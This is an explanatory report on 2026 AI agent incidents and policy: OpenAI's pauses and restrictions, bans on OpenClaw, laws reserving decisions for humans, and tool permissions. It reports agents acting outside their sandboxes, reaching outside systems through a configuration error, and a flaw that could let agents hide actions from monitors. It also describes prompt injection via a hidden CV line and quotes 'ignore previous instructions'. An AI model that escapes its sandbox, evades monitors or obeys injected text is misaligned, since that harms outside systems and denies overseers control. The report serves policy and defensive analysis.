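OpenAI's review of its past agent activity covered far more runs. Information Age reports that it spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The very low incident rate these figures imply is not meaningful, because many of the runs had no internet access and little opportunity to harm outsiders. One organisation might also have been the target of several incidents, and a review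 can count only what its search methods recognise.

Almost all of this happened in laboratories with the safeguards off, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows how much difference the safeguards make. That is a good reason not to apply the test results to an office assistant. But a large reduction can still leave many failures. As a hypothetical example, if unprotected agents attacked outside systems in one run in ten, protected ones might do so in one run in a thousand, or a thousand times in a million runs. The real rates would depend on the task, and few customers ask an agent to break into anything.

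Of these cases, only the gym booking came from ordinary use. It shows that an agent can harm a stranger during an everyday errand, but nobody knows how many similar errands went well. News reports are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm, because reporters don't cover harmless bookings and subtle failures may go unnoticed. Australia's planned reporting duty would produce a better count of incidents. To calculate a rate, regulators would also need to know how many tasks agents carry out, and with what access.

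Before July, a company might have assumed that agents would stop when they met a barrier, or that isolated agents would stay isolated. The incidents are evidence against both assumptions. A single well-documented exception is enough to show that such an assumption is unsafe, however rare the exceptions turn out to be. This supports keeping an agent's authority small, but it does not show how small that authority should be.

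### What OpenAI withdrew, paused and resumed

OpenAI also had trouble with persistence in an ordinary research task. It withdrew a long-horizon model (one that can pursue a single objective over a long period) from internal use and later restored it on a limited basis. OpenAI explained that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. One example comes from a test that asked the model to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. That task did not involve attacking anything, so the problem was not confined to agents that OpenAI had asked to behave like hackers.

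Persistence also makes such a model useful, because a researcher who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't want it to give up at the first error message. But a missing file and a deliberate restriction can both look like obstacles to the goal. OpenAI says it is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to keep to their original permissions when they come across new permissions.

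In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber security. The largest planned training run remained on hold after the two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, as it reported the following month in *Path to Astra*.

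The new protections failed in September, when an agent in training exploited a configuration error and reached another company's chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI responded by pausing both the training of its most capable models and its staff's use of finished ones for work that required tools. The August pause had not covered such use.

At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a release protects the public from a model's failures, but not the developer or the outside systems the model can reach from the laboratory. Both the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions mainly involved models that OpenAI had not released.

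Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, along with a new restriction. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. The restriction applies to research settings, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes from those in which customers use its released models.

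OpenAI had a practical reason for such a blunt rule. After July it had removed many of the connections through which models could reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging and checking identities. It then had teams of agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services. OpenAI says that it repaired the faults, and that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. These assurances are weaker than a claim that no route exists, and they come from the company that wanted to resume training.

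Outside checks have been partial. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs.

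## Bans and permission to use an agent at all

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute kept running agents but gave them less access. Earlier that year, other organisations had decided that their staff should not run certain agents at all. Most of these decisions concerned one program, OpenClaw.

A full ban forbids everyone in an organisation from using an agent for work on any machine. A narrower ban covers only certain devices or networks, so an employee cannot install the agent on an office computer but can still run it at home. Under a prior-permission rule, staff can use an agent only after someone in charge has approved it.

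Bans and permission requirements differ most in how they treat an agent that nobody has considered yet. If a company bans agents by name, staff may use a new one until somebody adds it to the list, whereas a company that requires prior permission makes them wait until somebody has assessed it. This matters when software changes quickly. OpenClaw had already been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and Chinese companies soon released their own versions under other names.

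### What OpenClaw does and what it can reach

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and connects to a language model of the user's choice. OpenClaw is the harness around that model, and it can open browser sessions, call other services, and read and write files, as China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) explains. People send it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or WeChat, for example to clear an inbox or check in for a flight. It keeps working when the user is offline.

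An agent that does these jobs needs access to the user's files, accounts and messages. It therefore has the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Users can also add "skills", extensions that other people write. About 12% of the skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace contained malware, according to *Agentic AI security risks*, a survey of the regulatory response by the law firm Freshfields. The share among the skills people installed may be quite different. The security company Censys found more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet, many leaking passwords or other credentials.

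The program also tends to bypass employers' usual checks on new software. It is free, so no purchasing department has to review it, and someone without technical training can install it in under an hour with a little guidance.

### The Chinese notices of March 2026

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times ran as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. Some notices banned certain employees, including staff at state-run banks, from installing it on office computers and on personal phones that used the employer's network. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval. Several recipients had to tell their superiors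 if they had already installed OpenClaw, so that it could be checked and possibly removed.

Reuters's two sources also gave different accounts. One said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, who worked at a government agency, said the agency had advised its staff not to install it but had not banned it.

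None of these people gave their names, because the notices were private or because they had no authority to speak to the press. Neither news agency named a bank or ministry that had received a notice, and the industry ministry and the state assets regulator did not immediately answer questions from either agency. Both agencies reported that warnings went out, apparently from separate sources, so that much is fairly certain. Nobody outside the government knows how many workplaces received a ban and how many received only advice. The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

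### Public advice and local subsidies

China's public advice was milder. A vulnerability database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published six recommendations, which appear in full in Sing Tao Headline's *OpenClaw｜工信部发布应用风险声明 提出用「龙虾」六大安全建议* (2026). Users should run the latest official version, keep the agent off the open internet and grant it only the permissions its task requires. They should confirm important actions, such as deleting files, sending data or changing system settings, or have a person approve them. They should also inspect a skill's code before installing it and keep detailed logs. The advice covers party and government bodies as well as companies and individuals, so the ministry evidently expected some officials to keep using OpenClaw.

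One of the recommendations is that users should not read untrusted documents or open links from unfamiliar sources. An agent that clears an inbox reads whatever strangers send, so anyone who followed this advice strictly would have to give up one of OpenClaw's main uses.

A research centre under the ministry separately warned industrial firms that OpenClaw does not always interpret instructions accurately and might publish confidential production data on the internet by mistake. An attacker who took over the agent could also disrupt the systems that control a plant.

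At the same time, local governments were offering companies money to build on the program. Tom's Hardware reported that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications. Other cities made similar offers and presented them as part of "AI plus", the national plan to spread AI through the economy.

A government can consistently keep a program off its own computers while helping companies to develop it, but some of the local enthusiasm for OpenClaw came from inside government. Futian, another district of Shenzhen, had used OpenClaw to create an agent for civil servants' work. A research centre under the city's health commission had just held an OpenClaw training session that thousands of people attended. Reuters could not establish whether the restrictions would end such government projects.

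### Companies and other governments

Three South Korean technology companies restricted OpenClaw before China acted. Naver, Kakao and Danggeun (known abroad as Karrot) told their employees about the restrictions in February 2026, according to Financial News (2026). Kakao's rule covered its internal network and work devices, and the company said it wanted to protect its information assets. The newspaper described these as the first bans on a particular AI tool that Korean companies had formally announced since early 2025, when many countries restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek.

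Meta also banned the program, over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). This source is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is weak evidence of Meta's reasons.

Hong Kong added a ban to an existing rule of prior permission. Government departments already had to assess the risks before installing any software, The Standard reported. On 16 March Sun Dong, the secretary for innovation and technology, said officials had reminded all departments not to install OpenClaw. He mentioned excessive permissions, data leaks and system intrusions, according to RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026). His own words in The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026) were narrower, referring to computers linked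 to the government network and a rule for "the present stage". Paul Chan, the financial secretary, was more enthusiastic and said the program could take over repetitive work, according to The Standard's *Financial chief calls for improvements to OpenClaw amid cybersecurity concerns*.

A rule can also depend on what the agent is used for. HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, strongly discourages staff from installing OpenClaw on university-managed computers and prohibits using it for university work. HKUST cites the sensitivity of research, student and administrative data.

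Data protection authorities have mostly issued warnings. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner advised people to give agents minimal access, run them on separate devices and keep the final decision on risky actions such as sending data. The Dutch authority warned in February of serious security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. In April, a Dutch minister, Aerdts, took up that warning in a written answer to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026). She called for great restraint with experimental agents and said people should not use them on systems holding sensitive or confidential data. Her reasons included hijacked accounts, users losing control of what an assistant does, and doubt about who is responsible for its actions.

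Dutch public bodies need a form of prior permission to use any agent. They must first carry out an impact assessment, for example on data protection or human rights, and be clear about the public purpose the agent serves. This may not have delayed much work so far, since a 2025 government survey found no sign that public bodies often used the more autonomous assistants.

Some governments have waited. Taiwan's digital ministry said in March that it would watch how agents developed before deciding whether to bring them into government systems (Taipei Times, 2026). In the United States, FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* mentions in one sentence that officials at the FBI and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement have voiced hesitation about agents. The article describes no formal rule at either agency and says only that federal technology officials who urge caution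 often want more transparency and explainability. Waiting affects staff much as a ban would, but nobody has to justify it or decide when it should end.

### Autonomy, data or foreign software

Governments and organisations sometimes ban agents for reasons other than autonomy. One way to identify the reason is to imagine changing one feature of the agent and ask whether the ban would still make sense. If the concern is autonomy, an agent that waits for approval at every step should be acceptable. If the concern is data, the agent could keep its autonomy as long as no confidential data left the organisation. If the concern is foreign software, a domestic agent with the same autonomy and access should be acceptable.

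In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security barred civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products because sensitive data could reach Beijing, according to *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026). The order has little to do with autonomy, since it applies equally to agents and to chatbots that only answer questions. Concerns about data and nationality are hard to separate in this case, because the department thinks the data is at risk because the company is Chinese.

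The Korean companies seem to have been worried about their data, which is the reason Kakao gave. Anthropic, an American company, says Naver has given its entire engineering organisation Claude Code, an agent Anthropic sells for writing and repairing software. Naver can therefore hardly object to agents in general, or to foreign ones. Digital Today reported that Kakao kept OpenClaw off its own network but let outside developers connect it to PlayMCP, a platform for testing tools.

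China's restrictions on OpenClaw have more mixed reasons behind them. Most of the official advice is about security and data, but the call for human approval before deletions and the warning about misunderstood instructions concern what the agent does on its own. The program's foreign origin probably mattered less. Anyone can inspect and adapt the code, Tencent and Alibaba have released their own versions, and users can connect it to a Chinese model. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported whether the notices also covered the Chinese versions.

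Claude Code is the hardest case to classify. *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that the ministry's vulnerability database warned of a "back door" in the program on 8 July 2026. According to the warning, versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 sent information such as users' region and identity to remote servers without consent. It told organisations to uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the back-door code, and to control and monitor the outside connections of development tools on their core networks. The newspaper printed no technical evidence and no reply from Anthropic.

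The database's warning about Claude Code was about data. It offered upgrading as a remedy, and an upgrade would not make the program less American or less autonomous. But if a Chinese state-owned firm removed Claude Code after reading the warning, its motive could be the alleged data leak, the program's American origin or its considerable autonomy.

The firm's next step would show more about its motive. If it installed the repaired version, it was protecting its data. If it switched to a Chinese coding agent with the same freedom, it was probably avoiding foreign software, though it might say it could no longer trust the supplier's updates. It would be limiting autonomy only if it also refused the Chinese agent or made that agent wait for approval.

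### Enforcing a ban, and what it costs

A ban is easy to state, and staff can follow it without understanding how agents work. Administrators can enforce it by searching the organisation's computers for the banned program and blocking its traffic. A ban is also reasonable while a program is only a few months old and researchers keep finding new security flaws in it, provided that somebody reviews the ban later. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, still did not isolate untrusted code unless the user switched that protection on, so an official reviewing a ban at that point would have had good reason to keep it.

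Checking is much harder on machines the organisation does not control. An employee could run OpenClaw on a laptop at home, sign it in to her work email and send it instructions from her phone, and the administrator would find nothing on her office computer. The Chinese bans that extended to personal phones and soldiers' families may have been meant to prevent this kind of use, but they regulated people's private lives.

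Little is known about how often staff use agents against their employers' rules. OpenClaw's use in South Korea kept growing despite the warnings, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea*. But this is weak evidence that staff ignored company bans, because the new users may all have worked elsewhere or used it only for personal tasks.

The better documented cases involve chatbots. Computable reported that an employee of a Dutch medical practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot although the practice had forbidden it. According to Pinsent Masons, the Dutch data protection authority received a growing number of reports of breaches from chatbot use at work and urged employers to adopt policies on AI tools. The medical practice's experience shows that a rule will not stop everyone who finds a tool useful. Whether the rule made matters worse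 is unclear from this case, since more of the staff might have done the same without it.

Hidden use of an agent is potentially more serious, because the agent can go on acting in the employee's accounts after she has stopped paying attention. She also has a reason not to report an accident, because she would have to admit that she broke the rule. Chinese standards officials seem to expect some hidden use. According to Freshfields, their draft guidelines from late March called on companies to keep a central register of approved agents and to scan their networks for unauthorised "shadow" agents.

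A ban also means losing the work that the agent would have done. Ankur Saini, a technology officer at the US Department of Transportation, works with the agency that inspects trucking and bus companies. The agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year for around 7 million drivers, and believes that many fraudulent operators escape inspection. Saini wants agents to request documents from these companies and do other low-risk tasks, FedScoop reported. He has not shown how many more frauds this would uncover. If he is right, some of the harm from keeping agents out falls on other road users, who have no say in the decision.

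Requiring prior permission can avoid part of this problem, because an organisation can approve a useful agent for one purpose and refuse it for another. But somebody has to assess each request, and employees who wait months for an answer are about as tempted to use the agent without approval as they would be under a ban.

Approvals also go out of date. A firm that had approved Claude Code before version 2.1.91 could have acquired the alleged back door through a routine update. It would have been following the advice the same Chinese database gave for OpenClaw in March, to install the latest official version. Approving only a particular version would prevent this, but it would also delay security fixes until someone had time to review them.

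## Decisions that the law reserves for people

Some laws restrict a kind of decision, such as dismissing an employee or refusing a loan, whatever system makes it. Unlike a ban on OpenClaw, they still apply if staff switch to a different agent. An employer under such a law may use any agent to gather evidence, but a person has to make the decision, confirm it or be available to change it.

These laws mainly protect people who had no say in whether to use the agent. If a company's agent deletes the company's files, the company bears the loss, but if a bank's agent wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears it. A loan officer can listen to the applicant's explanation, consider a fact that the form has no space for, and be held responsible for the decision. Loan officers can also be prejudiced, and their judgement can vary from day to day, so reserving the decision for them doesn't guarantee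 a fairer one.

The main rules differ in legal force. The EU's rule on automated decisions already binds companies, but the EU's newer duties for high-risk AI and California's law on dismissals do not apply until 2027 or later. China's scheme for agents is government policy, and an American bill on autonomous weapons has not become law.

### The EU rule on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The rule would not normally cover an agent that moves somebody's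 meeting.

Although Article 22 describes a right, it works as a prohibition. A company can break it even if nobody complains, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023. A company may automate a decision covered by the article only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

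A person may therefore become involved only after the decision. Suppose a lender's AI agent refuses a loan to an applicant who consented to an automated decision. The refusal can stand until she asks for a person to review it, and many applicants probably never ask.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a lender cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having a clerk press a button after each refusal. Human involvement counts under the guidelines only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. The United Kingdom put a similar test into law in 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

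### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help employers decide on promotions and dismissals. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

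These rules do not require a person to decide each case. A recruiter who watches an agent's results and can overrule them might satisfy Article 14 without reading most of the applications. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

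The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The earlier date covers uses such as recruitment and credit, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also lets them put more agents into use before the duties start. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply.

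### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to public and private employers. The statute, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers automated systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. That would include an agent that recommends dismissals and a simple statistical model that ranks warehouse staff by speed.

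An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. When a decision goes ahead, the employee receives written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

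The corroboration can be weaker than it sounds. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. A California State Assembly committee analysis described an earlier version of the bill as requiring "independent corroboration", but the final statute lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a delivery driver for lateness, but the clock in her van runs 20 minutes fast. A manager who compares the recommendation with the recorded times will find that they match. He would discover the fault only by looking elsewhere or asking her, which the statute does not require him to do.

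The statute also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, and lawyers expect the courts to have to define it, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The burden of proof helps employees, because once somebody has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employer that thinks its reliance was only secondary will not send a notice, so the employee may never learn that a system was used.

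Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. The objection was reasonable because employers use software to rank and sort so much routine work that staff might soon ignore the notices.

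Lawmakers also narrowed the 2026 bill. They removed a worker's right to sue for damages and replaced "worker" with "employee", according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). They also dropped "deactivation", the term for closing a gig worker's account, from the main provisions. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

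Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, though AI may still advise, PYMNTS reported.

### China's three classes of decision

China's scheme applies specifically to agents and covers their decisions in general. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and two other government bodies issued a policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates it into English. The policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and to have the final say over it.

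The policy does not assign any decisions to these classes, so it leaves open whether an agent may make a payment or approve a loan without asking. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where organisations may use agents, and may require the agents to be registered, tested or recalled. Entertainment and office work will rely more on self-assessment and industry rules.

It is also unclear what the final say means for a decision that the agent makes by itself. The user has the final say only if she hears about the action in time to stop it or can still undo it. Regulators could address this by placing irreversible decisions in the first two classes.

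In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official at the regulator said that agents' high autonomy and broad permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The Q&A also makes clear that the government wants agents to be more widely used. It wants adoption of agents and smart devices to exceed 90% by 2030, up from 40% in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. China also plans binding rules for agents, which may provide more detail.

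Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, made a similar promise on 4 November, when they launched a voluntary pact that gives users final control over "important matters", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

Both the policy and the pact give the final decision to the user, who may not be the person affected. When an agent screens job applicants, the user is the employer. The employer's right to overrule the agent does little for an applicant, because the employer may be happy with the result. Article 22 of the GDPR and the Californian law instead give rights to the person the decision affects.

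In a courtroom, the person using an agent has a legal duty to the people affected. In May, a Shenzhen court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide to agents for judges and court staff. Under the guide, agents may deliver documents and enter data, but only in an assisting role. The guide warns that judges' core powers could be "hollowed out" if agents improperly take them over.

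### Lethal force

In US weapons policy, the human decision can come well before an attack. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, so a commander could exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, area and time, and then let the weapon select targets within those limits. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without Congress.

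Anthropic wanted a firmer limit and refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier restricting military operations. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and that spring two federal courts disagreed on whether to suspend the measures during the litigation.

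The two sides disagreed about who should set the limit as well as what it should be. A supplier's contract restricts only that supplier's models, so the department can buy from a competitor with looser terms, whereas a statute would apply to every model. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would require human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills and would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The bill has not become law.

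### An agent that rejects applicants in small steps

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for one job and passes them to an agent. The agent sets aside 300 that lack a required certificate, scores the rest and sends a recruiter the top 20. She reads those carefully and chooses five people to interview, but nobody looks at the other 980 applications. The agent never takes a step called "reject", because it only filters, scores and sorts the applications.

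Under Article 22, the effect on each applicant matters more than what each step is called. The European guidelines treat the denial of a job opportunity as a significant effect, and 980 people were denied one without anyone considering their applications. Their rejections were therefore probably solely automated, even though the recruiter considered the other 20 carefully.

The Court of Justice considered a similar division of labour in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used its scores to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants might get no explanation of their score, because the bank could not give one and the agency would not have to. The case involved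 two companies, but the reasoning could plausibly extend to an agent and a recruiter in the same company.

The company might argue that it had too many applications for people to review. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically, under the exception for contracts. Rejected applicants could then ask for a person to intervene. The argument is weaker with 1,000 applications, since a recruiter could review them all in about 33 hours at two minutes each.

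The company might also split the agent into several small tools, because the AI Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A tool that only checked whether a certificate was attached might qualify. The scoring tool would still be high-risk, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics.

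The No Robo Bosses Act would not help these applicants, because it does not cover hiring. Separate regulations from California's privacy agency do cover it, and their duties for automated decisions apply from January 2027. The Act's protection for existing staff can also fail when an agent acts in small steps. If an agent gives a shop assistant fewer shifts each week until she resigns, her employer can argue that it neither disciplined nor dismissed her. The vetoed bill's broader scope would have helped here, because it included job assignments.

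### A person who signs whatever the agent proposes

Suppose an agent at a ride-hailing company proposes closing 60 drivers' accounts for fraud. A manager approves all 60 closures in ten minutes, or about ten seconds per case, and his name appears on every letter to the drivers.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on similar account closures in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the human role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualified its reviewers to judge the cases. By that reasoning, Article 22 would still apply to the 60 closures despite the manager's signature.

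His perfect approval rate is only weak evidence that he reviewed the proposals carelessly. If the agent is right in 99% of cases, a careful manager would still approve all 60 proposals in more than half of such batches. The ten seconds, what he could see on his screen and whether he had the power to refuse are better evidence.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. This removes the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for these decisions, but courts will still have to decide whether a ten-second approval counts as a human decision.

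If the drivers were employees in California, the manager's signature might be enough to show that the company had not relied "solely" on the agent. The company would still have relied on it primarily, so the manager would have to corroborate each case. The civil penalty for skipping that review is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager half an hour and costs $30, a company that cared only about money would skip it whenever the chance of a penalty was below 6%. That estimate leaves out punitive damages and legal fees, which public prosecutors can seek, and the possibility that one careless dismissal involves several violations.

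A conscientious reviewer can also depend too heavily on the agent. Suppose the manager spends an hour on one case but reads only the agent's summary, which omits the driver's explanation that her phone had been stolen. He has the time and authority to refuse, but the agent has chosen the facts he sees. Under the European guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. This is harder to check with an agent than with a simple score, because agents often collect the evidence as well as assess it. Experiments on human oversight have found that reviewers can miss errors even when they have the full file.

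Hearing from the person affected would help, but Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view and contest the result only when a decision is solely automated. If a bank adds a competent reviewer to its loan refusals, the article no longer applies and applicants lose those rights. The reviewer may then decide a case without having to hear from the applicant.

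## Permissions for using tools

Permissions are the settings that determine which tools an agent can use, on which data and for how long. For example, a company that must leave dismissals to a manager still has to stop its agent from closing an employee's account by itself, and it can do this with permissions. The harness and the systems behind the tools enforce these settings, so the model cannot get around them by producing different text.

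### Why a written instruction is weaker

The company could instead write "never close an account" in the agent's standing instructions. The model would usually comply, but a prompt injection could lead it to ignore that instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix. He compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send their own commands separately from the visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

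In David C's example of prompt injection, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in hers telling the model to approve her for interview. Developers can make this attack harder by marking the CV as data or by training the model to give their own instructions priority. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" helps much less, because an attacker can keep rewording the line. David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and he advises them to rely on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same request whatever the model has read.

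Designers should assume that a successful prompt injection lets the attacker use the agent's tools directly. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and another programmer: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a job application could then do only what the applicant could, so it could not open other candidates' files.

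Instructions are still useful because they can influence behaviour that permissions can't, such as politeness, and because a model that follows them will less often attempt something that the software has to block.

### Seven ways to limit access

An online shop that uses an agent to answer customers' complaints could start by giving the agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys, which prove who is making a request, and want organisations to keep a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the register. These checks make it harder for an attacker's program to pose as the agent. A separate identity also keeps the agent from inheriting an employee's access. If the support manager lent the agent her login, it could see everything she can, including her team's salaries,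 and the logs would not show whether she or the agent had opened a file.

Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on 21 October, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026). He thinks today's models are too immature for that unless an agency manages its risks well, has analysed its networks and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. This was one official's judgement, but his department already vets AI tools and defines access rights.

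A list of approved tools limits which tools an agent can use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend listing particular versions as well as names, and checking them regularly. The list protects against "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close to that of a genuine one. But it does not control how the agent uses an approved tool. For example, an agent with an approved email program can still write to anyone.

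Separate read and write rights allow more precise limits. The shop might let its agent read orders but not change them, so that a misunderstanding cannot corrupt the accounts. The six agencies also suggest splitting work between roles such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", which carries out actions, so that the agent that reads strangers' messages cannot act on them. They want agents to be unable to write to logs or change their own privileges. The limit on logs would have stopped the update agent in their earlier example from erasing the firewall logs. An agent with read-only access can still leak data if it can also send messages.

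A credential is a password or digital key that gives access to a system. A thief who copies one that lasts a year may be able to use it for months. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when an agent needs them, and withdrawing extra rights as soon as the subtask is finished. This also removes access that everybody has forgotten about. Short expiry times aren't enough by themselves, because a program making one call a second could still make 900 calls with a stolen key that expires after 15 minutes.

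The agencies want a central service to decide on each request, so that agents don't rely on outdated permissions, as their customer support agent did when it saved a permission at start-up and used it all day. Such checks take time, which is a problem for programs that exchange many quick messages. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that the delay may be more acceptable for agents because they work over longer timescales. If a model spent five seconds choosing a call, a check lasting a twentieth of a second would add only 1% to the wait.

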